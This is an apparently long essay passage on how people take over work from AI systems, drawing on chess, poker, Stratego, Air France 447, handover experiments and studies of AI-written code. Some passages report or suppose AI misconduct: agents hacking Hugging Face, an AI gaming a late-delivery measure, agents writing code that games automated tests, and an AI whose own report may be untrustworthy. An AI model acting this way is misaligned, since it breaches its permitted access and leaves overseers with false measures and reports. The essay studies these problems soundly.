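A company that asks its senior staff whether their colleagues could cope with such a situation may get too optimistic an answer. Bilalić and colleagues showed 12 other strong players both solutions from the first experiment and asked how many people would find the shorter checkmate. The players predicted that 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters would find it, but only 18 per cent of masters and no candidate masters did. The familiar solution in that experiment still won the game, only more slowly, so the results do not show that experts would choose a familiar solution that led to disaster.

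### Do engines leave positions like these?

Positions chosen by engines may be unusually narrow or unfamiliar for people, but this is only an inference. The studies of blunders and expertise used positions from human games or problems that researchers had prepared.

An inherited position may leave little margin for error because an engine that assumes perfect play values a winning position with one winning move exactly as much as one with ten. Its evaluations therefore don't steer it toward or away from positions with only one winning move. Anderson and colleagues raised the related question of whether strong human players steer their opponents into positions with a high blunder potential, but left it for later research.

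*Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, provides indirect evidence that engine evaluations do not capture differences in difficulty. Park compared the results of human games from 1,661 opening positions, all rated almost exactly equal by Stockfish, with the results predicted by the players' ratings. White did better than predicted in some positions, and Black did in others. The pattern largely held in games between entirely different accounts, and the disadvantaged side also spent longer thinking.

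The typical difference was only about two percentage points. Some of it may come from who plays these openings, since players chose them themselves. People reached all the positions in ordinary games, so the study can't show whether an engine would lead them into harder ones.

Evidence is mixed on how unfamiliar AI moves are to people. In Pair Go, AlphaGo played moves that went against tradition. But in *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines*, Levene and Bar-Ilan found a strong association between the moves in two opening books, one compiled from human games and the other from engine games. They looked at only 26 positions and used engines from before AlphaZero, so today's engines may differ more from humans, especially after the opening.

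Both claims are easy to test in chess. Researchers could take positions after an engine's moves and after human moves, and match them by win probability. To see whether the engine's positions are narrower, and by how much, they could count how many of the available moves would lower that probability by, say, ten percentage points or more. They could measure how strange the positions are by checking how often similar arrangements of pieces appear in human games.

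### The same difficulties outside games

Margins are narrow when only a few of the available actions are safe and people can't reliably tell which. This can happen without a board, an opponent or fixed rules. Researchers can count the safe moves exactly in chess, but a plant has no list of legal moves and no solved table of outcomes. An engineer might instead estimate what share of a valve's range keeps the reactor at a safe temperature. If that share falls from three quarters to a twentieth after the controller's changes, the operator has a much harder task, even if the reactor is running perfectly when they take over.

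Unlike a chess engine, a plant controller may have a reason to leave narrow margins, because spare coolant costs money and a lower temperature reduces output. But an operator who notices a wrong valve setting in time can often turn it back, while a chess player cannot take back a move.

Experts in other fields also do worse on unfamiliar problems. Gobet and colleagues cite studies of medicine, political science and the design of experiments in which experts outside their speciality fell back on general methods and lost part of their advantage. Corbyn reports that Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet suggested that academics who judge research outside their specialities may be less competent than people assume. They thought the effect could be even stronger there than in chess because academic specialities differ more, but they were extrapolating from chess and had not tested the idea on reviewers.

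Companies need to know whether the controller's settings are hard to take over because they are unfamiliar or because they leave little margin for error. Practice at those settings would make them more familiar to operators but would not widen the margin.

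## What changes when people cannot see the whole situation?

A chess player who takes over a narrow or unfamiliar position can at least see all of it. The pieces on the board and the side to move determine almost everything that can happen next. The new player also needs to know which sides may still castle and whether a pawn can capture en passant (a special capture that is legal for one move only). Players can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, or when a position occurs for the third time, so the new player needs that move count and a list of recent positions. In Go, the ko rule stops players from recapturing back and forth forever. Its simplest form requires knowing only the previous position.

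Mathematicians say that a state has the Markov property if, for anyone who knows it in full, the earlier history adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next:

P(next state | present state, action, history) = P(next state | present state, action)

Chess meets this condition once the state includes castling and en passant rights and the counts used for the repetition and fifty-move rules. The opponent's earlier moves may reveal their habits, but the best move against perfect play does not depend on that history.

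The best move in chess or Go does not depend on why the engine made its earlier moves. If the engine moved a knight to prepare an attack, a strong enough player can find the attack from the board alone. A weaker player may miss it, and an explanation would help. Gu Li and Lian Xiao could see every stone in the Pair Go game and still hesitated for long periods. They lacked understanding, which they could in principle have gained by thinking longer.

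### What a successor has to infer

At the chemical plant, thinking longer may not be enough. Suppose a deposit has built up inside a cooling pipe where there is no sensor, and the controller has compensated for weeks by opening a valve wider. The operator who takes over sees a normal temperature and a valve open wider than usual. Returning the valve to its familiar setting could overheat the reactor. But the operator would see the same readings if the pipe were clear and the controller had opened the valve to get more output.

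A company's staff may also have to discover pending commitments. The AI that ran purchasing might have promised a supplier a large order next quarter in return for early deliveries now, and the order may not be in the accounts yet. Or an AI that manages a computer network might have given an outside contractor access overnight, planning to remove it in the morning. If someone switches the AI off at midnight, the access remains, and a list of current settings may not show that it was meant to be temporary.

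In all these cases the successor has to work with a belief, meaning a probability for each condition the system might be in. An AI that copes well with partial observability has to keep something similar, usually by remembering past readings and actions. If people lose that memory when they switch the AI off, they take over the plant without the information that made it manageable, and a state that would be easy to handle with that information might be dangerous without it. This is an additional reason for the first of the five lessons, that strong play does not by itself leave manageable situations, and it does not arise in chess.

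Hidden information also changes what a skill-compatible AI would have to do. The expector, the chess engine that allowed for its partner's habits, only had to predict how its partner would play a position both could see. A compatible controller would also have to allow for what the operator will know. Some remedies, such as recording why a valve is open or putting an end date on temporary access, would reduce output little or not at all. Compatibility could therefore reduce performance less here than in chess, at least for the part of the problem that good records can solve.

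### What it costs not to know

Suppose the operator is deciding whether to return the plant to full output. There is an 80 per cent chance that the cooling pipe is clear, in which case this gains 1 unit of value, and a 20 per cent chance that it is blocked, in which case it loses 10. The expected value is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2

If waiting is worth zero, the operator should wait, even though acting would probably turn out well. An operator who can first find out whether the pipe is clear will act only when it is, which gives

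0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

The inspection is therefore worth 0.8 to an operator who would otherwise have waited, and 2.0 to one who would otherwise have gone ahead.

Most inspections are imperfect. If one is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the pipe is clear or blocked, acting only when it indicates a clear pipe is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.52. With accuracy q, the value is 0.8q − 2(1 − q), or 2.8q − 2, which is positive only when q exceeds about 71 per cent. An inspection that is right 70 per cent of the time is no use to this operator, because acting on a blocked pipe loses ten times as much as acting on a clear one gains.

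False information can be worse than none. An operator who wrongly believes that the chance of a blockage is 5 per cent will expect to gain 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 by acting, and so will go ahead, although the true expected value is still −1.2.

The operator now also has to find out what state the system is in. A capable operator might spend the first half hour checking sensors and reading logs while output stays low. By the measures used in chess, this would count as a run of poor moves, because a chess move never has to reveal anything about the board. The example also leaves out the harm that waiting does if the reactor is heating up, so the value of an inspection depends on how much time the operator has.

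### Losing track before the takeover

A chess player who ignored an engine's first 30 moves could still see the whole position on the board, but plant operators who stop paying attention may miss events that they cannot recover from the panel later. Automation researchers say such operators lose situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means for the task and foreseeing what is likely to come next.

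Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to reach decisions, took over part of the work, and the researchers varied how much control people kept before the system failed. Lower awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the level of control was a major factor in how much awareness people lost. The researchers concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they had shifted from processing information actively to receiving it passively. People watching a program choose the next turn don't have to think about where it leads, as they would if they were choosing it themselves.

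This evidence is about how long people took to decide, and a slower decision can still be a good one. Automation can also let skills fade or change the feedback people receive, and Endsley and Kiris name both as possible causes of trouble after it fails.

Leaving people part of the work does not always help them stay aware of the whole situation. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options, perhaps because people who no longer had to choose could pay more attention to what was going on. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* says a medium degree of automation is supposed to be the best compromise, but notes that few studies had compared degrees systematically and that their results were mixed. A company that makes a manager approve each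 of its AI's purchases therefore can't assume that the manager knows what the AI has been doing. It could check by stopping the system now and then and asking the manager about outstanding orders.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots had to take over from an autopilot, not an AI, with unreliable instrument readings. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, published the official account in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

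The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the measured speeds no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which controls engine power. On one display the speed dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

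The copilots took over a fairly forgiving situation. In BEA's simulation of roughly the first minute without pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. However, the autothrust had been slowing the aircraft slightly, as the crew had asked, and when it disconnected, the engines stayed at 84 per cent on their speed scale, below the 95 per cent needed for level flight. The pilot raised the thrust 13 seconds later, but by then the aircraft was already climbing fast because he had pulled the nose up sharply.

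The aircraft rose from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. Both copilots noticed the loss of airspeed readings within seconds, but neither called for the procedure that covers it. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed, but the warning screen showed a series of messages about the consequences and none that clearly indicated the disagreement itself. BEA concluded that the copilots probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings.

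The speed readings soon recovered. The left display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right for at most 61. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. It then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speeds fell so low that the computers rejected the readings it depended on. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

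The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He could see the instruments, but he had missed the sequence of events, which BEA considered made a diagnosis very difficult. He would have had to question his colleagues, and there was no time. A strong player who takes over a chess game midway has no comparable handicap.

Missing information alone does not explain the crash. BEA studied 13 other cases in which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, in one case for three minutes and 20 seconds. The autopilot disconnected every time, but every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Those pilots generally held a cruising attitude or descended, although the data and the crews' accounts showed no evidence that any of them had applied the official procedure. BEA also attributed the crash partly to the crew's surprise, the design of the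 displays and the lack of training in manual flight at high altitude.

The other crews' restraint fits the cooling pipe example, where it is better to avoid drastic action until its likely effect is clearer. But BEA left a 2003 flight out of the 13 cases because it had no report from the crew. Both pilots on that flight had made violent control movements.

### Passing on what the last worker knew

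The captain on flight 447 had to depend on two colleagues who did not understand what had happened. In calmer conditions, a worker who is leaving can write a handover report, and software can compare it with the system's records. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment on this.

Thirteen students each played a computer game loosely based on a hospital ward. They had ten minutes to fetch medicines and carry messages for five patients, with an unrelated memory task halfway through. They could not finish, and then had five minutes to write a report for a successor who had never seen the game. The system had logged movements and deliveries but not conversations, so the logs left out some of the patients' needs, which only the students knew.

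The researchers' program used a language model to extract facts from each report, then compared them with the log, marked contradictions and removed outdated facts. The model then wrote a new report from the result. The researchers scored each report by comparing it with the true state of the game and estimating how much searching it would save a successor. A vague but correct statement earned partial credit. For example, a report that narrowed five possible rooms to two earned 1 − 2/5, or 60 per cent.

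By this estimate, the students' own reports saved a median of 159 units of searching. The combined reports saved 549, which was also more than reports based on the log alone. The researchers separately calculated that false statements would waste a median of 136 units of effort with the students' reports, 46 with the combined reports and zero with those from the log alone. Adding a person's account to the log thus supplied missing information but also introduced errors that the log could not correct.

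When the researchers simply gave the same language model both sources and asked for a summary, the median waste from false statements was 180 units. But a newer model did as well from the raw sources as with the program's help. The processing may therefore matter less as models improve, though there is still a case for using both sources.

Nobody resumed the game from any of these reports, so the experiment did not measure whether they helped. The scores are estimates for an imaginary successor and depend on the researchers' assumptions about how long it takes to find things. The researchers also gave no credit for advice such as "Focus on one patient at a time", although knowledge of this kind made up about 35 per cent of the students' reports on average.

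The outgoing worker was also a person. An AI may remember its own actions far better than a student does, but directors who switched it off because they no longer trusted it would also have reason to doubt its report. They would need logs that the AI could not alter. Even those logs would seldom record the deposit in the cooling pipe unless someone had installed a sensor there.

Complete logs can also be far too long to read. In August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises investigating an incident in which the company's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had hacked the AI company Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports about 1,200 agents over seven days in July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages,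 according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Reading all the messages at one a minute would take nearly 1,200 hours, while three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144. The investigators only had to work out what had happened, not carry on the agents' work. Staff who inherit two years of a general AI's decisions would have to rely on searches, samples and summaries, and another AI would probably have to write the summaries.

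### What games with hidden information add

AIs can play extremely well even when some information is hidden. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league in StarCraft II, a real-time war game. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of human experts at Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identities of their opponent's pieces. These AIs played their games to the end themselves, so the results do not measure how well a person could have taken over halfway.

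The rules of Stratego and StarCraft show what a person taking over from an AI would be missing. Each Stratego player starts with 40 pieces, of which seven (six bombs and a flag) can never move. Without other information, a given enemy piece has a 17.5 per cent chance of being one of those seven, but if it has moved, the chance is zero. The successor can't tell a piece that has moved from one that hasn't just by looking at the board, so they need the history the AI had. In StarCraft, players see only what is near their own units and buildings. They can send a unit to look further, but that unit is then unavailable for other work and may be destroyed.

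Poker has a subtler difficulty. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and a player can bet another 100 in the last round. An opponent who calls risks 100 to win 200, so calling breaks even when a third of such bets are bluffs. Suppose the way the AI plays brings it to this point with 40 strong hands for every 60 weak ones. It can then bet all 40 strong hands and bluff with 20 of the weak ones, so a third of its bets are bluffs and the opponent has nothing to exploit.

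Now a person takes over and bluffs with every weak hand, wrongly assuming that the AI reaches this point with only 20 weak hands for every 40 strong ones. The real ratio is 60 to 40, so over many such takeovers, 60 of every 100 bets will be bluffs. An opponent who notices can call, gaining 200 chips against a bluff and losing 100 against a strong hand, for an average gain of 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 80 chips per call. The person knows their own cards and every bet so far, but not how the AI would have played other hands.

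This difficulty carries over mainly to work such as negotiation, where the other side tries to guess what is being hidden, rather than to work such as running a reactor. A supplier who has dealt with a purchasing AI for two years may know how often it carries out a threat to buy elsewhere, while the staff who take over the negotiations may not know this.

In other respects these games are easier than running a plant. A poker player knows which 52 cards are in the deck, and a Stratego player knows which pieces the opponent started with, but a plant operator may face a fault that nobody has listed.

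Researchers could use Stratego to test how much a successor's lack of history matters. An AI would play the first half of a game, and a person would finish it. The person would get either the current board alone, the board and a record of all earlier moves, or the board, the record and the AI's estimates of the hidden pieces. Because the experimenters know what every piece is, they could measure how accurate the person's beliefs were separately from how well the person played.

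## What changes when the rules are not fixed?

A person who takes over a chess game knows every legal move and can work out what the board will look like after each one. What they learned from earlier games also still holds, because the rules have not changed. Staff who take over from a general AI would lack these advantages even with perfect records. They might know which orders are outstanding but not that the AI's new purchasing software lets them cancel an order within 24 hours, or that cancelling one order ends a discount on all the others.

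Fixed rules hold constant the set of available actions and the probability of each next state given the present state and an action. An AI can change both while it works by rewriting software, renegotiating contracts or replacing equipment.

Chess variants help to separate the effects of changed rules from those of unfamiliarity. *Go-Go-Go* (2026), which presents a version of Go without turns, sorts variants by what they alter. Some change the starting position, some change particular rules, and a few overturn an assumption so basic that players seldom think about it, such as that they can see their opponent's pieces. Office staff make such assumptions too, and may go on believing that somebody checks each invoice before the company pays it long after the AI has dropped that step.

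### The same rules from an unfamiliar start

Chess960, which Bobby Fischer proposed in 1996, shuffles the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 arrangements. The pieces move as usual, so players face unfamiliar positions but still know what each move does.

Salant, Spenkuch and Almog (2025), in *The Memory Premium*, studied 147,357 players on the website Lichess whose first Chess960 game was rated and played as White. Half of them had already played at least 276 games of standard chess on the site. Overall, the players lost 61 per cent of these first Chess960 games and won 36 per cent, for an average score of about 0.37, although moving first is normally a slight advantage. That score corresponds to a deficit of about 90 Elo points. Many of their opponents had presumably played Chess960 before, so the deficit is not a clean measure of the effect of unfamiliarity.

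The researchers concentrated on White's first move. A move's quality in standard chess explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in its quality across the shuffled positions. Players were still 3.8 to 4.5 percentage points more likely to choose a given move if they had played it before in standard chess, a large effect given that the average move had only a 5 per cent chance of being chosen. Stronger players showed this tendency about as much as weaker ones. It faded with practice, settling at about 2.5 points after some 25 games.

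Relying on memory was often sensible, because remembered moves were on average better than the other moves people chose, except in the starting positions least like the standard one. The first move also matters little by itself. A first move about 30 centipawns better raised White's chance of winning by roughly one percentage point, so relying on memory cannot explain most of the losses. For a company, this suggests that staff will fall back on old routines after taking over from an AI, and that these routines will serve them reasonably well unless the AI has changed a great deal.

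Old habits were stronger in players who had returned to standard chess between their first and second games of Chess960. In the second game, a remembered move had an advantage of 3.9 percentage points among these players and 2.7 among the others. Players chose what to play, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, operators who divide their time between an altered plant and an unaltered one might find it harder to adjust.

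Shuffled starting positions do not seem harder in general than the standard one. Barthelemy (2025), in *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, used Stockfish to estimate how much information a player needs to tell the best move from the second best over each side's first ten moves. The total ranged from 2.6 to 17.2 bits across the 960 positions, and the standard position was close to average. That makes unfamiliarity the more likely reason for the newcomers' difficulties. However, this measure, like his entropy measure, counts a choice between two equally good moves as hard.

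A program can lose much more playing strength in unfamiliar positions than people appear to. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), a small chess network was rated 2054 in fast games of standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960 against other programs. Ratings from different pools are hard to compare, but a drop of around 500 points is very large. If Maia has the same weakness, experiments that use it in place of people would overstate how badly people cope with very unfamiliar positions.

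### When a rule changes

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained AlphaZero from scratch on nine versions of chess, most with a single rule change. For each version, they then estimated the value of the pieces from 10,000 games AlphaZero played against itself.

In one version of chess, pawns can also move sideways. The knight moves as before, but its value falls from 3.05 pawns to 1.8, and the rook's falls from 5.63 to 2.99. Giving up a knight for two pawns therefore loses about one pawn's worth in ordinary chess but gains 0.2 in the new version. A sound rule of thumb can become bad advice because another part of the game has changed. Something similar could happen to a company whose AI has negotiated the right to return unsold goods. Ordering too much would no longer be an expensive mistake, but buyers who kept their old caution would still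 order too little.

It is hard to tell from a rule's wording how much changing it will matter. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, judged that counting stalemate as a win had little effect except in certain endings. (Stalemate, in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, is normally a draw.) He found some patterns in chess with sideways pawn moves "alien" and thought the variant required players to rethink how they approach any position. Sideways pawn moves made up 11.4 per cent of AlphaZero's moves in that variant.

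The damage can also take a long time to appear. The Chigorin Defence is a slightly inferior but playable opening for Black in ordinary chess. In a small preliminary sample of slower games where pawns could also move sideways, AlphaZero won every time against it. White won through a long-term advantage rather than a quick trick, so a person who relied on the old opening might not notice the problem for many moves.

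All of this evidence comes from AlphaZero playing itself. Tomašev and colleagues suggested that what AlphaZero finds hard to calculate may also be hard for people, but they did not test this. AlphaZero also had two advantages that staff taking over from an AI would lack. It knew each new rule exactly, and it could play the equivalent of decades of human games in a day.

### What happens to experts

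In 1989 the psychologists Frensch and Sternberg had expert and novice players of the card game bridge play against a computer under altered rules. As Bilalić and colleagues describe the results, changes to how the game looked hurt the novices more, while changes to its deep structure hurt the experts more. According to *Expertise as mental set*, the experts had difficulty adapting to a new procedure for bidding, the stage in which players compete to set the terms of the hand. The usual explanation is that experts have practised their methods until they use them automatically, which makes the methods harder to replace.

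Experts still played the altered game better than novices. If an expert's score falls from 80 to 60 and a novice's from 50 to 45, for example, the expert has lost four times as many points but is still the better person to put in charge. The bridge results therefore give a company no reason to prefer beginners, but they are a reason to expect less of its veterans than their record suggests.

Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules creates a new game, at which a bridge expert is no longer an expert, so the experiment cannot show that experts are inflexible in their own field. This is a fair point about expertise, but it doesn't help an operator, who has to run the altered plant even if it counts as a new field.

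According to *Expertise as mental set*, Marchant and colleagues found in 1991 that expert accountants were less likely than novices to correctly apply a tax law they had just read about, which ruled out some standard business deductions. One reason the novices did better outright here, unlike in bridge, may be that the old answer was so well established that the experts had little reason to think afresh. In *Performance 0 Behavior*, Huguenard, Prietula and Lerch (1989) use "fragility" for the way experts' performance declines as a task's properties change, and describe it as known but little understood.

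The bridge players and accountants were told that the rules had changed. After a takeover, staff may have to notice for themselves that a procedure has changed. Suppose a supplier rejects 90 per cent of orders if its ordering procedure has changed and 10 per cent if it hasn't. If only one procedure in 100 has changed, a rejected order raises the chance that this one has from 1 per cent to about 8. If half have changed, it raises the chance from 50 per cent to 90. So what staff should conclude from the same evidence depends on how many procedures the AI has changed.

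People tend not to allow enough for this. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) reports that people under-reacted most often in unstable systems with precise signals, and over-reacted most often in stable systems with noisy ones. If the pattern holds at work, staff who inherit a heavily altered company will be too slow to conclude that another procedure has changed, even when the signs are clear. Critics often object that participants in such experiments face unfamiliar tasks with little chance to learn, but staff taking over from AI may well be in the same position.

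### Does skill at chess transfer?

Research gives little support for the idea that a company can prepare for changing rules by hiring or training people to be good at thinking in general, perhaps through chess. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combined the results of experiments on children and young adolescents who had received chess lessons. On average, the lessons did seem to improve their results on cognitive and school tests, by 0.34 standard deviations.

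However, only one of the chess experiments had an active control group, whose members do some other new activity. Without such a group, the gain could come from the excitement of starting something new or the expectation of improving. The experiment that had one found a gain of 0.10. Music lessons, for which there is more evidence, showed the same pattern, with a gain of 0.25 against passive control groups and 0.03 against active ones. Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher on cognitive ability than non-players, but this may be because people with greater ability are more likely to take up the game and do well at it.

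Whether chess makes people better at other tasks is a separate question from whether findings about chess players hold for other people. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* mentions that researchers have called chess the "drosophila", or fruit fly, of cognitive science. Biologists learn about human heredity from fruit flies because flies and humans share some of the same mechanisms. Studying chess players could teach us about plant operators for the same reason, even if no operator benefits from playing chess.

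Sala and Gobet's explanation for the lack of transfer makes the lesson about unfamiliar situations more plausible outside chess. They argue that the patterns chess players remember are too specific to be useful elsewhere. If an operator's skill is equally specific to one plant, the operator may lose much of it when a controller alters that plant, as the lesson predicts. The size of the loss could still differ, since chess players are not typical of the people who would have to take over.

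### When the old way of working has gone

The company whose AI ran purchasing might have an emergency plan under which staff go back to placing orders by phone. Before the company adopted the AI, eight buyers ordered by phone from 40 local suppliers, and a warehouse held three weeks' stock. The AI then found 12 cheaper suppliers that accept orders only through software. The buyers left, the company gave up its warehouse, and several of the old suppliers closed after losing its business. Each step saved money but made the emergency plan harder to carry out, though nobody decided to abolish it.

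When the directors switch the AI off, the company has four days' stock left. Hiring and training buyers would take eight weeks, finding suppliers ten, and fitting out a warehouse six. Even if it did all three at once, the company could not return to the old process for ten weeks. The process needs all its parts, so it is less likely to survive than any one of them. If the staff, the suppliers and the warehouse each had an independent 80 per cent chance of still being available, the chance of having all three would be 0.8³, or about 51 per cent.

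Chess also has irreversible moves, since pawns never move backwards and captured pieces don't return. But a player who takes over from an engine can see which pieces are gone, and the engine cannot have changed how the remaining ones move. The directors, however, may not discover what they have lost until they try to use it.

In one of the chess variants AlphaZero played, pawns can retreat one square at a time. This variant was among those with the most draws. Tomašev and colleagues thought retreating helped players defend bad positions more than it helped them attack. Kramnik noted that players could push their pawns further forward early on because they could bring them back later. A company that keeps its old process working may likewise be able to let an AI make bolder changes, because it can undo them.

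Keeping a manual process working would cost money, however. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that people will have to take over, and a working manual process would then save £4 million, it is worth paying up to £200,000 a year to maintain it. A purchasing AI whose only objective was to cut costs would have no reason to spend that. The skill-compatible chess engines gave up some playing strength to help their partners, but they didn't have to do anything to keep the legal moves available, because the rules of chess are fixed.

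### Where the rules do stay fixed

Some takeovers are closer to chess, and particularly to Chess960, where players face an unfamiliar starting position under familiar rules. A controller can change a reactor's settings, but not the laws of physics. Each kilogram of cooling water carries away about 4.2 kilojoules for every degree it warms, so ten kilograms a second warming by 20 degrees remove about 10 × 4.2 × 20 = 840 kilowatts of heat. If the controller has cut the flow to five kilograms a second, the water must warm by 40 degrees to remove the same heat. An operator can work this out for settings they have never used. Many engineering limits, such as the pressure a sound vessel can withstand, also stay the same whoever was in control.

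Even machines have some rules that can change, because people or software set them. Aerodynamics did not change during Air France flight 447, but the flight controls lost their stall protection. Similarly, a learned controller in a plant, or the engineers who installed it, might have changed which valve a switch operates. The operator then needs to know which parts of the plant depend only on physics and which also depend on a program that somebody may have rewritten.

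Office and political work has far fewer fixed limits to rely on, because it depends mostly on contracts, permissions, laws and customs. Staff can't work out from first principles what a contract allows or how a ministry will respond to a request. But unlike a reactor operator, who can't negotiate how much cooling the reactor needs, they may be able to get a rule changed in their favour, for instance by persuading a supplier to accept orders by phone for a month.

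## What changes when there is no agreed measure of success?

When a company's directors take over from a general AI, they may have no good way to tell whether a step such as persuading a supplier to take orders by phone for a month is an improvement. A chess player who takes over from an engine, by contrast, knows what counts as winning and knows that the engine was trying to win. An engine can also score the inherited position and every later move.

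Suppose staff take over a company's purchasing from an AI. Costs are 12 per cent lower than two years ago, the company has a dozen new suppliers, and it holds four days' stock. The staff can't readily tell whether this is a good position. They may not know whether the AI was aiming for low costs, reliable deliveries or only good figures in the directors' monthly report, so they don't know which of its choices to trust. If they order more stock and costs rise, they can't tell from the costs alone whether they have repaired a weakness or wasted money.

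### Why success can be hard to judge

Sometimes everyone agrees on the goal but nobody can measure progress towards it in time. Everyone at the chemical plant wants to avoid an explosion. Suppose the controller's new settings have raised the annual risk of one from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The plant would still have a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of getting through ten years without an explosion, compared with 99 per cent at the old settings. The operator can therefore learn very little from ten safe years about which risk they have inherited. They can watch for near misses instead, but this helps only if near misses are a good guide to explosions.

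In other cases people disagree about the goal itself. Suppose the directors all accept that the AI's purchasing system rates 9 out of 10 for cost and 2 for resilience, and that a system that holds more stock would rate 5 and 8. A finance director who gives cost a weight of 0.8 scores the AI's system at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 and the alternative at 5.6. A director who weights the two equally scores them at 5.5 and 6.5. The two directors therefore disagree about whether adding stock is a correction or a mistake. More data won't resolve this, so someone with authority has to decide.

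An AI may also do well on a measure without serving its purpose. If the directors ask for fewer late deliveries, the AI can promise customers later dates. The staff who take over then inherit an excellent record on late deliveries, but their customers wait longer than before. The goal is clear and the measurement is accurate, but the figure stops being informative once the AI works to improve it.

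### Code that passes its tests

Software is the best available evidence of how much these problems matter, because people already take over code written by AI. Programmers also have something a little like an engine's score in automated tests, which are small programs that run the code and check that it gives the right results.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with human judgement in its *Research Update* (2025). Researchers gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and judged by hand whether the resulting code could be added to the project without substantial extra work. They looked for faults such as missing functions, too few tests, poor documentation and breaches of the project's formatting rules. The agents, which dated from early 2025, often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood. The sample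 was small, and one commenter on METR's post wanted the study repeated with another model, saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users intended and gaming the tests.

A later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes and either accept each one or ask for revisions. According to daily.dev's summary, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the pass rate in automated grading, and they would not have merged about half of the changes that passed. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failures in the main function.

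Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also had them judge changes written by people and adjusted the AIs' scores for how often they rejected those. For example, if maintainers accepted 70 per cent of the human changes and 35 per cent of an AI's, the AI's adjusted score would be 35/70, or 50 per cent. In the actual results, the AIs' adjusted scores were still only about half their scores from automated grading.

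The maintainers' opinion is more relevant to human fallback than the test result, because maintainers have to work with the code afterwards. However, the revisions they request can be minor, so the rejected half was not necessarily useless or hard to repair.

Passing a test may also mean less when the task is difficult. Suppose an AI keeps rewriting a change until it passes. On an easy task, each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of being sound and a 10 per cent chance of passing despite a serious fault, so 30/(30 + 10), or 75 per cent, of the changes it hands over are sound. On a hard task, each attempt has only a 5 per cent chance of being sound and the same 10 per cent chance of passing with a fault, so only a third are sound. A successor who looks only at the test results can't tell the two sets of changes apart, because every change passed.

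### Can new developers extend the code?

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, came closer to a takeover by having new people continue the work. Of their 151 participants, 95 per cent were professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people each added a feature to a small web application for finding recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, the other 75 each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI. Forty worked on code written with AI help and 35 on code written without it.

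The goal, code that other people can easily change, was clear but hard to measure, so Borg and colleagues used four substitutes. These included CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has features known to make it hard to understand, and test coverage, the share of the code that automated tests run.

| Result in the second phase | Code written with AI help | Code written without AI |
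|---|---|---|
| Median time to finish | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The typical person with AI-assisted code finished 37 minutes sooner, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 90 minutes sooner to 38 minutes later. The researchers planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only a 57 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17 per cent chance of detecting a small one. The result is good evidence against a very large effect in either direction, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

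The results of the experiment by Borg and colleagues also cover only the people who succeeded. Of the 225 people assigned to the second phase, 150 never submitted a version that passed the acceptance tests. Anyone who gave up because the inherited code confused them is missing from the results. This may not have happened often, since more than half of those who dropped out of the first phase had never started, and the solutions that nobody extended in the second phase had about the same CodeHealth as the others. But the people who fail to take over matter most for fallback, so a future experiment should follow them up.

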